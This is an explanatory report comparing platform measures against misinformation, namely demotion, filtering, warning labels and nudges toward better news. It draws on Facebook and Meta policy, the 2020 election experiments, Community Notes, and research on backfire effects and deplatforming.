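# Nudging readers toward better news instead of demoting or filtering misinformation

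## What are the two ways of dealing with low-quality news?

News feeds on platforms such as Facebook and X carry some articles that are false, misleading or badly sourced. The company that runs a feed can remove these articles, rank them lower or mark them as false, or it can leave them where they are and offer the reader something better. Most technical work has gone into the first approach, and the case for the second rests partly on the claim that the first does not work on everybody.

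In December 2017 Facebook replaced a measure of the first kind with one closer to the second. For most of that year it had put a "Disputed" flag on articles that outside fact-checkers judged false. Now it showed a box of "Related Articles" with the story instead. In the company's announcement, *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, Lyons cited academic research suggesting that a strong image such as a red flag may entrench the belief Facebook wanted to weaken. Later studies have not reliably found this effect, according to the review *Countering Misinformation*. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Getting Rid Of Its Fact-Checking Label* also describes practical problems with the flag. It appeared only after at least two fact-checkers had found a link completely false, which took three days on average, and readers then needed several clicks to reach the fact-check. The new box could show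 a single fact-check immediately, including one with a milder verdict such as "mostly true".

Facebook had tested the two designs. Lyons reported that people shared a hoax less often when it came with Related Articles than when it carried the flag, but gave no figure for the drop. Clicks on the hoax did not change, according to Engadget's *Facebook swaps fake article flags for fact-checked links* (2017).

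The test settles little about the two approaches, because many of the related articles were fact-checks, which correct a story less conspicuously than a flag does but don't give the reader an alternative to it. Su (2017), in *New Test With Related Articles*, traces the feature to 2013, when Facebook built it to offer people more to read on the same topic after they had read an article. In April 2017 Facebook began testing it before people clicked on an article, so a user might see several articles from other publishers under a much-discussed one on a medical advance. Fact-checks became a regular part of the related-articles box that August.

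*In Related News, That Was Wrong* (Bode and Vraga, 2015) had already found that the content of related stories matters. Bode and Vraga showed people a post containing misinformation and varied whether the related stories confirmed it, corrected it or did both. Misperceptions fell significantly when the stories corrected the post. This is evidence for correcting misinformation through related stories, but not much evidence for offering better news in general. Facebook also kept acting against the hoaxes. In the same announcement, Lyons called demotion "one of our best weapons" and said a demoted article typically lost 80 percent of its traffic.

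### How a feed ranks news

Demotion is a change in ranking, so it helps to know how ranking works. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, which Facebook's parent company updated in June 2026, lists four steps for posts from the friends, groups and pages that a user follows:

1. The system gathers every post it could show, leaving out those that Meta has flagged for breaking its Community Standards.
2. A lightweight model picks about 500 of the most relevant posts, using signals such as who wrote a post and how the user has dealt with that person before. Here the system also reduces the distribution of content that Meta considers problematic.
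3. Further models predict what the user will do with each post, for instance scroll past it, or follow a link to an outside website and stay there for some time.
4. The system turns the predictions into a relevance score and puts the posts in order.

Meta explains elsewhere that most people have more posts waiting than they could look through in one session. A post ranked 400th is therefore still available, but hardly anyone will see it.

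Filtering keeps an item out of a feed or off a platform, and it happens at the first step in Meta's scheme. Demotion ranks an item lower so that fewer people see it, but leaves it available. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* likewise distinguishes content that the company does not allow from content whose distribution it reduces. The size of the reduction can depend on how often the poster has broken the rules and on the system's confidence in its prediction.

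Facebook has shortened its published list of reasons for demoting content. According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company stopped using "broadly untrusted" news publishers as a ranking signal in March 2023. In July 2025 it removed fourteen guidelines, including those on unoriginal news articles and sensationalist health content.

### What counts as low quality

*Countering Misinformation* defines misinformation as any false or misleading information. An article can be misleading without being factually wrong if it distorts facts, leaves out context or draws a conclusion that does not follow. People can also spread misinformation without meaning any harm. Low-quality news is a broader category that depends on how a publisher works. A website that hides its owners, never corrects its mistakes and sells articles to advertisers produces low-quality news even when everything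 it publishes is true.

Judging publishers instead of articles has a practical advantage. In *Trustworthy misinformation mitigation with soft information nudging*, the paper that contrasts the two approaches most directly, Horne, Gruppi and Adalı (2019) point out that skilled campaigns mix correct and incorrect claims, and that whether a claim is correct can depend heavily on context. Software that sorts articles into "fake" and "real" handles these cases badly. Rating the source avoids this problem, but it can't show with certainty whether any one article is accurate.

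The best-known ratings come from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists and editors assess news websites. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* sets out nine criteria. Each is pass or fail, with no partial credit, and the points add up to 100:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
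| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

An accurate site that fails all four transparency criteria, the last four in the table, still scores 75, which NewsGuard calls "Generally Credible". A site that publishes a significant amount of false content loses 22 points and may well lose the next 18 too, because NewsGuard lists that failure among the possible reasons for failing the next criterion. If it loses both but passes everything else, it scores 60, "Credible with Exceptions". It would probably drop further, since a site that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected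 can also lose the points for corrections. Until NewsGuard began to display the score itself, it gave sites a green mark from 60 upward and a red one below, as its *Note to Users* explains.

Researchers use such ratings to build a quality score, a number from 0 to 1 for how reliable a news source is. Horne and colleagues rescaled NewsGuard's scores to that range. They then gave a 0 to any source that Open Sources or Media Bias/Fact Check, two other rating projects, had placed in categories such as "conspiracy" or "unreliable". A quality score thus depends on several human judgments, which people dispute.

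### From removal to a changed default

A nudge is a concept from behavioral economics. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined it in their 2008 book *Nudge* as any feature of the "choice architecture", the setting in which people choose, that predictably changes their behavior without forbidding an option or changing their economic incentives much. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. In their example, placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. People always choose within some choice architecture. They pick the top items of a list more often even when the order is arbitrary, and they rarely change defaults such as a phone's ringtone. Horne and colleagues observe that a feed that loads new posts endlessly already steers its users toward passive reading.

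The main measures against low-quality news range from those that act on the low-quality item itself to those that act on what surrounds it.

| Measure | What the platform does | What the reader can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (filtering) | Keeps the item out of the feed or off the platform | Look for it somewhere else |
| Demotion | Ranks the item lower | Scroll far enough, or go to the publisher's own page |
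| Warning label | Attaches a judgment or added context to the item | Open and share it |
| Accuracy prompt | Reminds the reader to think about accuracy | Open and share it |
| Offered alternative | Shows a better item next to it | Read either, both or neither |
| Changed default | Starts the reader off with reliable sources | Follow other sources |

A changed default is at the bottom of the order, but it may affect what people read more than a label in the middle, because so few people change their settings. Horne and colleagues suggest changing the default for new accounts, so that their first feed contains reliable and varied sources.

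Unlike the other methods, the accuracy prompt changes neither the poor item nor the better one. It typically asks people whether a single headline, often a non-political one, is accurate. *Countering Misinformation* describes a field study by Pennycook and colleagues, who sent this question to Twitter users with a history of sharing low-quality, conservative-leaning sources. The quality of what they shared then rose, mainly because they shared more from outlets such as the New York Times and CNN. The effect is generally small, though, and 4 of the 14 laboratory studies in one meta-analysis showed none.

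Platforms seldom use one measure alone. Meta has a separate policy for the United States, but elsewhere it uses nearly every measure in the upper half of the scale on stories that its fact-checking partners rate false. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* lists reduced distribution, a warning label, extra information from fact-checkers and a pop-up that shows debunking articles to anyone about to share the story. Meta removes falsehoods that add to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm.

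In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, a crowdsourced way of adding context to misleading posts, in 16 Latin American countries as a step toward replacing professional fact-checking there. Its Oversight Board objected that the notes themselves often rely on fact-checks, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). On the scale above, a Community Note counts as a warning label, even though users write it instead of professional fact-checkers.

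### Where the line runs

Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge does not by itself separate nudging from demotion. Demotion forbids nothing and only changes the order of a list, which is a textbook nudge. Putting fruit at eye level also means putting something else lower down. If demotion is not a nudge under their definition, it is because a nudge must be easy to avoid. Readers who don't know what the platform has pushed down cannot easily find it, and a loss of 80 percent of traffic suggests that few do.

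Promoting a good article also lowers other posts, though it doesn't target the poor ones. If a reader looks at the first 30 posts in a session and the platform lifts an article from place 200 to place 10, every post from 10 to 199 moves down one place. The post that was at 30 drops out of sight, whether it is a hoax or a family photo. But if the platform lifts 30 good articles from further down into the top 30, it pushes everything that was there out of view, which amounts to demotion.

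Labels are also hard to classify, because they both inform the reader and discredit the article. *NudgeCred* (Bhuiyan, Horning and colleagues, 2021) groups warning labels with downranking when it surveys what platforms do, but counts warnings as nudges when it describes its own tool. The tool, a browser extension for Twitter, highlights tweets from mainstream outlets in green, or in yellow if other users have questioned them in the replies, and makes tweets from non-mainstream sources less visible. The paper calls all three nudges, although the last is close to demotion.

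The effect of a mark is also hard to predict. In their two-week pilot with 52 people, before the green highlight existed, users who saw the yellow highlight rated the tweets it marked as slightly more credible than the control group did (0.71 against 0.67). The designers had intended the opposite. Perhaps users took any highlight as a recommendation when the other mainstream tweets had none. In the later experiment, with 430 people and both colors, yellow lowered credibility and green raised it.

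From here on, this report uses a narrower definition of a nudge, which must add or highlight a better option and leave the worse one within reach. Other publishers' reports shown under a dubious article qualify, as does the green highlight. A default feed of reliable sources also qualifies if users can easily add others. Demotion, filtering, and warning labels that offer nothing else to read do not. An accuracy prompt is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense but belongs to neither approach. A fact-check in the Related Articles box is still a mixed case, because the better option it adds is a refutation of the worse one.

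### The three claims

Horne and colleagues make three claims for alternatives, which need separate testing.

Suppressing misinformation does not work on some readers. People with extreme or conspiratorial views may ignore a correction, see it as partisan or take it as further proof of the conspiracy. Some leave for platforms with lighter moderation, such as Gab and Bitchute. Horne and colleagues accept, however, that flagging false news can reduce how much people share it.

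Readers accept alternatives more readily than suppression because nobody has taken anything away from them. In 2017, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who studies misinformation, told BuzzFeed News that the new Related Articles design seemed less intrusive than the flag and so was likely to be "more palatable to users". But the failure of suppression does not imply that readers will accept alternatives, because someone who distrusts a platform enough to ignore its warnings may ignore its recommendations too.

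Horne and colleagues propose Trust Nudging, a recommendation model that aims to move readers toward better news in small steps. They argue that this works better than recommending a top-rated source to everyone, because a regular reader of a conspiracy site is unlikely to accept a neutral newspaper but might accept a source that is only somewhat better and otherwise much like the ones they know. They tried the model in a simulation with four invented reader profiles.

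## What do demotion and filtering achieve?

Solid evidence shows that demotion and filtering reduce how many people see low-quality news, but not that they change what people believe. A large experiment published in July 2026 cut users' exposure to such news and found no measurable effect on their beliefs. Both findings apply only to the posts a platform catches, which may be a small part of the misleading material on it.

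### From a suspect post to a lower rank

Meta's fact-checking system is the best documented. It ran in the United States until April 2025 and still runs in other countries. User reports and classifiers (programs that sort posts into categories) fill a queue of suspect posts. Outside fact-checkers choose from the queue and give priority to claims that are "timely, trending and consequential", according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. Opinions and politicians' speech are exempt from fact-checking.

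The Board had found earlier that fact-checkers never review the overwhelming majority of the suspect posts in their queue, partly for lack of resources. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, notes in a commentary for UTS (2026) that Meta's partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020. Meta could let classifiers decide instead, but a post that warns against a false claim about vaccines uses many of the same words as a post that spreads it. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Find Evidence Facebook Policy to Prevent Vaccine Misinformation Produced Only Temporary Progress* reports that Facebook's own researchers saw that the company's algorithms had trouble telling harmful content from helpful content.

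Once a fact-checker has rated a post, matching software looks for copies and applies the same verdict to them, so a few hundred verdicts can cover many more posts. Rizoiu gives a figure of about 180 million labelled pieces of content for 2020. Matching also spreads a wrong verdict to every copy it finds, and it may miss a screenshot or a reworded version.

A verdict of "false" also counts as a strike against the source. Under the rule that Facebook described in 2020, two strikes in 90 days made an account a "repeat offender", and Facebook could then reduce the distribution of everything the account posted. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* points out loopholes in this rule. A group's administrator could cancel a strike by deleting the post, and the owner of a page or website could cancel one by adding a correction. Rewarding corrections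 is sensible, but a publisher could wait until a story had been widely read before correcting it. A site that published one false story every four months would never have become a repeat offender. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) announced a similar penalty for individual users.

The last step is to rank content lower or remove it. Meta removes falsehoods that risk physical harm or are likely to interfere with political processes such as elections. It can demote other content that fact-checkers rate false, stop recommending it and reject ads that contain it.

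Platforms sometimes disagree about whether to demote a story or filter it. In October 2020 the New York Post ran a story about alleged emails concerning a meeting between Joe Biden and an adviser to a Ukrainian energy company. Facebook limited the story's distribution, and Twitter blocked links to it. The platforms' response itself became news, according to Fortune's *The perils of letting social media titans correct misinformation* (2020), and within a day Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called it "unacceptable" to block links without giving context. Platforms also attribute some removals to technical errors. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reports that Meta blamed glitches for removals that affected an American protest movement and the Brazilian election, while critics complained of suppression.

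### How much reach a source loses

The 80 percent loss of traffic that Lyons reported applies to a single article after Facebook demotes it. The loss seems smaller across everything a repeat offender posts. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* compared periods when a source had at least two recent strikes with the source's other periods. Engagement per article (total reactions, shares and comments) was 41 percent lower for the median website in one set of 275 and 47 percent lower in another set of 168. The median drop was 31 percent for 138 public groups. It was 16 percent for groups whose administrators had publicly complained of a penalty, though these groups may not be typical.

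These measures are indirect. The researchers could not see how often people viewed a post, and they had only an incomplete set of fact-checks from which to infer when Facebook was applying a penalty. They think their figures probably understate the effect.

However, they also found that total engagement with the repeat offenders did not fall in the long run. Engagement with the groups showed no trend during 2021. Engagement with the websites fell after mid-2020, but so did sharing of the same websites on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. Among the groups that had complained of a penalty, about 10 percent of posts with links led to low-credibility websites both before and after the notice.

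*It's the Algorithm* offers a cleaner test because the researchers randomly chose which readers would see a demoted link. They worked with the search engine DuckDuckGo on more than 463,000 results pages for searches about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, all of which included links to Russian state-affiliated outlets with a record of publishing false information. Without any intervention, users clicked such a link 5.84 percent of the time. Strong demotion cut this by about half, to 2.90 percent, and a weaker version cut it by nearly 30 percent. Users did not abandon the page more often, so most of them presumably clicked on something else. People reading a feed, unlike people using a search engine, have not asked for anything in particular, but a link's position matters in both settings.

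Facebook's feed provides evidence from the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election. The company made 63 temporary emergency, or "break-glass", changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used Facebook data on more than a thousand news sources and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24 percent. They could not tie the drop to particular changes because Facebook has not disclosed when most of them took effect. A surge in false stories about the election could also have affected the estimate. Some Facebook employees have said the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

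### Why delay matters

False stories often spread mostly within hours or days. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) estimated how this affects a platform that acts late. They adapted a model of infectious disease to Twitter during the 2020 election. In the model, a story spreads faster when accounts with many followers post about it, and more slowly as the audience becomes saturated and new topics come up. They fitted the model to 10.5 million posts from 454 bursts of sharing, then simulated what would have happened under different policies.

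| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts about the false stories |
|---|---|
| Remove all posts on a story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Remove all posts on a story after four hours | 55.6% |
| Make a story 10% less viral after four hours | 45.3% |
| Persuade all users to share 10% less misinformation | 26.4% |
| Ban verified accounts after three false stories | 12.7% |
| Combine modest versions of several measures | 53.3% |

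Waiting three and a half hours longer to remove a story makes removal about 38 percentage points less effective. Facebook's old "Disputed" flag required two verdicts, which took three days on average. Slightly slowing a story's spread achieves nearly as much as removing it at the same time. This favors demotion, because a platform can slow a story before it is sure the story is false.

The combined policy is mild. The platform slows 5 percent of the content after two hours and, after four hours, removes a fifth of that, or 1 percent of the total. A prompt cuts users' sharing of misinformation by 10 percent, accounts that Twitter had already banned stay banned, and a three-strikes rule applies to verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. A stricter combination reaches 63.0 percent.

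These numbers come from a simulation of one platform in 2020, and the first three rows assume that the platform recognizes every false story. If it acts on only a fifth of them, the benefit is much smaller. The model also covers only the bursts. In the data, a quarter of engagement with a story came after its largest burst, when a late fact-check could still have done some good.

### The 2020 election experiment

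Seeing less misinformation does not necessarily change people's minds. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, a collaboration between academics and Meta. They first measured how much content from untrustworthy sources all active American adults on the two platforms saw. They counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes based on fact-checkers' ratings. The sources were pages, groups and websites on Facebook, and public accounts on Instagram. Most of the figures below appear in AdNews' *Cutting misinformation on Facebook and Instagram changed nothing* (2026), and the number of accounts comes from Rizoiu.

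| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Adult US accounts in the analysis | 231 million | 200 million |
| Untrustworthy share of what the median user saw | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Users who received about 80% of all untrustworthy content | 23% (53 million) | 11% (22 million) |
| Untrustworthy share for the most exposed 2.5% of users | 14% or more | 10% or more |
| Average daily views in the experiment, without and with the intervention | 5.6 and 2.6 | 22.9 and 10.6 |

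Exposure was therefore low for most people but high for a minority of tens of millions. Among the most exposed 2.5 percent of users, roughly 60 percent of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups came from untrustworthy sources. This is compatible with the much lower figure in the table, because a feed also contains posts from friends and posts unrelated to politics.

Most of the exposure came from sources users had chosen to follow, rather than from recommendations or reshared posts. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues had described a similar pattern in a 2024 review of earlier research, in which a narrow fringe with strong motives to seek out false and inflammatory content accounted for most of the exposure.

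The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, with nearly 16,000 users who had agreed to take part. Meta removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of a random half of them, so the experiment tested filtering, not demotion.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues report that exposure in the feed fell by about 70 percent on both platforms. The daily views in the table fell by only 54 percent, probably because they include content that people saw outside the feed, for example by opening a group directly. The intervention did not affect that content. On Facebook, the numbers fit if participants would have seen about 4.3 untrustworthy posts a day in the feed and 1.3 elsewhere without the intervention. Cutting 4.3 by 70 percent leaves 1.3, and adding the 1.3 from elsewhere gives a total of 2.6. This split is an inference from the two percentages, but the same reasoning works for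 Instagram.

The researchers had chosen ten outcomes for each platform in advance, including belief in false claims, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, political polarization, trust in the media and attitudes to the election. None of the ten changed measurably. The result was the same among people who had seen the most untrustworthy content beforehand, although the estimates for this group are less precise.

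Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, offers an explanation in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media*: people who encounter such content already hold strong views and may look for material that supports them. If so, their exposure results from their beliefs, and removing some of the content for three months would leave those beliefs in place. The exposure data fit this account, since most of the untrustworthy sources people saw were ones they followed. Other experiments from the same election, which reordered the feed, removed reshared posts or paid people to leave the platforms, also barely changed political attitudes in the short run.

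### What the experiment could not test

Rizoiu considers the study good science but objects to the conclusions that companies might draw from it. One objection is that Meta removed few posts, about 3 of the 250 that a participant saw on Facebook each day and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. So small a change would be unlikely to overturn political attitudes formed over decades. The objection is weaker for the heaviest consumers, who had more posts to remove and showed no change either, but the estimates for this group are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

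Facebook's break-glass measures, which began around early November, in the middle of the experiment, also reduced untrustworthy content for everyone, including the comparison group. This probably weakened the experiment somewhat, but it can't explain the result by itself, because the treated participants still saw less than half as much untrustworthy content as the comparison group.

Bagchi and colleagues raised the issue about a different experiment, in which Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook's usual ranking with a chronological feed over the same three months. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower under the usual ranking, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm protects its users. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may have caused a considerable part of this difference. They add that a platform that knows researchers are studying it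 could change its algorithm to look better, and that people outside the company might not notice.

The most serious limitation is that a source counted as untrustworthy only if fact-checkers had caught it. Everything else counted as trustworthy, including sources that nobody had checked and influence operations that change accounts before collecting two strikes. The low exposure figures therefore cover only repeat offenders that Meta had detected.

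Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured how headlines from 130 COVID-19 vaccine stories affected survey participants' intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Links that fact-checkers flagged were more harmful per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per American user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

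One of the unflagged stories was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. More than 50 million Facebook users saw it, and it had over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. The article was factual, but readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the vaccine's risk. The Tribune is a mainstream newspaper, so a system that demotes unreliable publishers would have missed the article, and so would one that recommends better publishers.

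The figure of 46 is a prediction from survey answers about intentions, so it doesn't measure how many people went without a vaccine. It also doesn't prove that fact-checking was useless, because Facebook reduces the distribution of flagged content, and some flagged links may have had few views for that reason.

Meta's involvement in the election study is also a reason for some caution. Twelve of the study's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and Meta paid for recruitment and data collection. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but they depended on Meta's data and systems. An independent evaluator of the wider project called this "independence by permission". Another reason for caution is that the participants were volunteers, who may differ from other users.

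The experiment also could not detect how filtering these sources for all users might change what people talk about and what publishers find worth producing. Meta changed the feeds of only about 8,000 people. Their friends went on reading and discussing the same stories, and the publishers barely lost any readers.

### What an added alternative cannot do

Demotion cuts the reach of a bad story directly, whatever readers think of the practice. Offering an alternative does so only if readers choose it over the bad story, and *It's the Algorithm* suggests that they often don't. In its experiment, demotion halved clicks on misinformation. A row of related news stories at the top of the page raised clicks on news links by 40 percent, but had no statistically significant effect on clicks on misinformation. Such a row can get people to read more reliable news, but stopping a false story before it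 spreads would require demotion.

Demotion also works faster than nudging. A platform can lower a story's rank in millions of feeds within minutes of deciding to. Changing readers' habits through recommendations takes longer, and most of the false stories in the simulation by Bak-Coleman and colleagues would have stopped spreading by then.

Demotion also protects people who never make a deliberate choice about news. Someone who scrolls past a false headline without clicking has still seen it, and placing a better article underneath does not undo that. Demotion would keep most of these people from seeing the headline. But this benefit may have been limited on Facebook in 2020, since most exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow.

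Finally, demotion can shrink the audience for a publisher's false stories, which reduces the advertising money they bring in and gives the publisher less reason to produce them. A nudge toward better news leaves the publisher with every reader who ignores the nudge. Facebook's penalties did reduce engagement per article, but total engagement held steady, which suggests that repeat offenders found ways to make up for the loss.

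Removing misinformation can send readers to other sources of it. When Facebook acted against anti-vaccine content, posts on anti-vaccine pages fell to about half the number expected from earlier trends, but engagement with such content did not stay down. Tech Policy Press reports that the removals may have driven more attention to websites that routinely promote misinformation.

### Meta's change of policy

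Much of this pipeline no longer exists in the United States, where Meta ended its fact-checking program in April 2025 after announcing the change that January. Without fact-checkers' verdicts, there are none of the strikes that the election experiment relied on. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues write that their intervention is "no longer possible" there and warn that exposure to problematic content could increase considerably. They also note that their results provide little evidence about the effects of abolishing such penalties. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* confirmed in June 2026 that the rules on removal had stayed the same.

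Meta replaced its fact-checkers with Community Notes. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and an algorithm publishes a note when enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Unlike a fact-checker's verdict, a note does not demote the post, count as a strike against the poster, or affect the poster's earnings. Notes can also appear on opinions and on politicians' posts, which the fact-checkers were not allowed to rate.

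Community notes are also rare and slow. Meta reported in September 2025 that it published only about 6 percent of the notes that contributors wrote. On X, whose algorithm Meta adopted, one study found an average delay of 26 hours and another found 65.7 hours. Rizoiu observes that people share a post less once it carries a note, but by then the post has typically gone viral.

In its March 2026 opinion, the Oversight Board expressed "serious doubts" about how far notes can deal with misinformation linked to harm. It cited delays, the small number of published notes and their dependence on reliable outside sources, including professional fact-checkers. Rizoiu reads this as a judgment that notes are an inadequate substitute for fact-checking. The Board did not go quite that far, as Meta had not asked it to compare the two systems and it made no recommendation on whether to keep fact-checking.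 It also welcomed the fact that notes add information without restricting speech.

The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some refuted claims by politicians, but many gave opinions or context that readers did not need. Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

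Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, though with less money. By the time of the Latin American test in September, the Oversight Board (2026) had taken a firmer position. It opposed replacing fact-checking with notes, and it also asked Meta to review how notes perform in the United States before expanding them. The Board was still waiting for Meta's first report on how the company would weigh the risks in each country.

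## Do readers resist demotion, filtering and warnings?

Even when a platform catches a false story early, it may not persuade the people who believe it. Horne and colleagues expect this resistance from readers with extreme or conspiratorial views, who may dismiss a correction from an organization they distrust, treat it as further proof of a conspiracy, or see demotion as censorship and leave for another site.

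Horne and colleagues concede that fact-checking can discourage politicians from lying, and that conspiracy media's move to fringe sites may slow the flow of misinformation to everyone else. But their argument is about a minority of readers, so evidence that suppression works on average does not refute it.

### Corrections rarely backfire

In 2010, Nyhan and another political scientist, Jason Reifler, reported that a correction can strengthen the false belief it is meant to correct, which they called a "backfire effect." They gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and added a correction to some copies. One article could give the impression that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction just before the US invasion. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read it without the correction agreed that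 Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 64 percent of those who read it with the correction.

Only 33 conservatives took part, so if about half of them saw each version, the difference is roughly five people. A few months later, Nyhan and Reifler ran a modified version with simpler wording, and the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons existed. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, points out that the effect appeared in only two of their five experiments. Many people still took the study to mean that all corrections are counterproductive.

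Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the effect on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016) reported early results in which it appeared on one of 36 issues, again the Iraqi weapons. The finished paper covers 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and concludes that none of the corrections triggered it. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections worked on 85 percent of the issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. This is strong evidence against backfire as a general rule, but weaker evidence about committed conspiracy theorists, because averages for all liberals or all conservatives could hide the reaction of a few.

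Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist for other reasons. The effects of corrections wear off, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claims. The belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States became more common after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. Corrections also often don't reach the people who read the false claims. In the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Only 3 percent of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

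Many readers who seem to ignore corrections have therefore probably never seen one. A platform can fix this part of the problem with a label, which appears wherever the story does.

### Warnings from distrusted fact-checkers

In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues tested two such labels in a May 2017 online experiment with 2,994 people. Most participants saw nine headlines laid out as on Facebook: three true ones, three false ones favorable to Donald Trump and three false ones unfavorable to him. For some of them, four of the six false headlines carried a tag that read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" and named the fact-checking organizations Snopes and PolitiFact.

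On average, 29 percent of participants considered a false headline accurate when it had no tag. The figure was 19 percent with a "Disputed" tag, the wording Facebook used at the time, and 16 percent with a "Rated false" tag.

Trump's supporters trusted fact-checkers much less than his opponents did, but "Rated false" tags lowered the perceived accuracy of pro-Trump headlines by almost the same amount in both groups: 0.38 points among supporters and 0.37 among opponents, on a four-point scale. This suggests that people don't simply ignore warnings from organizations they distrust. On anti-Trump headlines, the tag had a larger effect on his opponents, who were inclined to believe them. Clayton and colleagues also found no consistent sign that the tags worked differently on people who had believed other political falsehoods at the start of the survey.

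However, the experiment was an easy test for the tags, because most participants had probably never seen the headlines before, and they answered right after seeing the tag. A belief someone has held for years would be harder to change. Neither tag measurably reduced how willing people said they were to share a story.

Some participants also saw a general warning about misleading articles, modeled on one that Facebook had put at the top of its feed. It lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 points and that of true headlines by 0.12. The tags on individual stories had no measurable effect on the perceived accuracy of true headlines. According to *Countering Misinformation*, media literacy tips and some games that teach players to recognize fake news can also make people doubt true news. A general warning may therefore do more harm than good when the aim is to move readers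 to better news, because it makes them doubt that news as well.

### What happens after a ban

The claim that suppression drives people to other platforms has more support, but most of the evidence is about bans, which close a community or expel a user and so are much harsher than demotion.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities to websites that their leaders set up. The_Donald supported Trump, and Incels was a forum for men who call themselves involuntary celibates. Daily posts fell by about 55 percent for The_Donald and 73 percent for Incels between the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it, and both communities attracted far fewer newcomers.

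The average member posted more on the new sites than on Reddit, but the people who moved had already been heavy posters, so the higher average doesn't show that moving made them more active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 users of The_Donald by username and found that they typically posted about 43 percent less after the move. The most active quarter posted about a quarter as much as before. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since people who post unusually often in one period tend to post less in the next.

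The researchers used Google software to find toxic posts among those that mentioned a community's favorite targets, such as leftists for The_Donald. The toxic share of these posts rose by 0.9 percentage points for The_Donald right after the move, a 42 percent increase over its earlier average, and then slowly declined. It did not change significantly for Incels.

Conspiracy communities seem to survive bans better than others, which fits Horne and colleagues' argument. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared two communities that Reddit had banned, a QAnon community and one that mocked fat people. Members of each regrouped on Voat, where they were generally much more toxic than on Reddit. Toxicity rose more among QAnon followers who left Reddit completely than among those who kept using it.

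*Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms* (2022) found that people who joined a fringe site while staying on Reddit became more toxic on Reddit, and that the effect grew with time and activity on the fringe site.

A ban can still do more good than harm overall. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that banned influencers received less attention online overall. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that, after a mass ban of Reddit communities, many toxic users left and those who stayed became 6.6 percent less toxic on average, though around 5 percent of users became markedly more toxic. Horne and colleagues are concerned about this kind of minority, but these studies measured attention and hostile language, not belief in false news.

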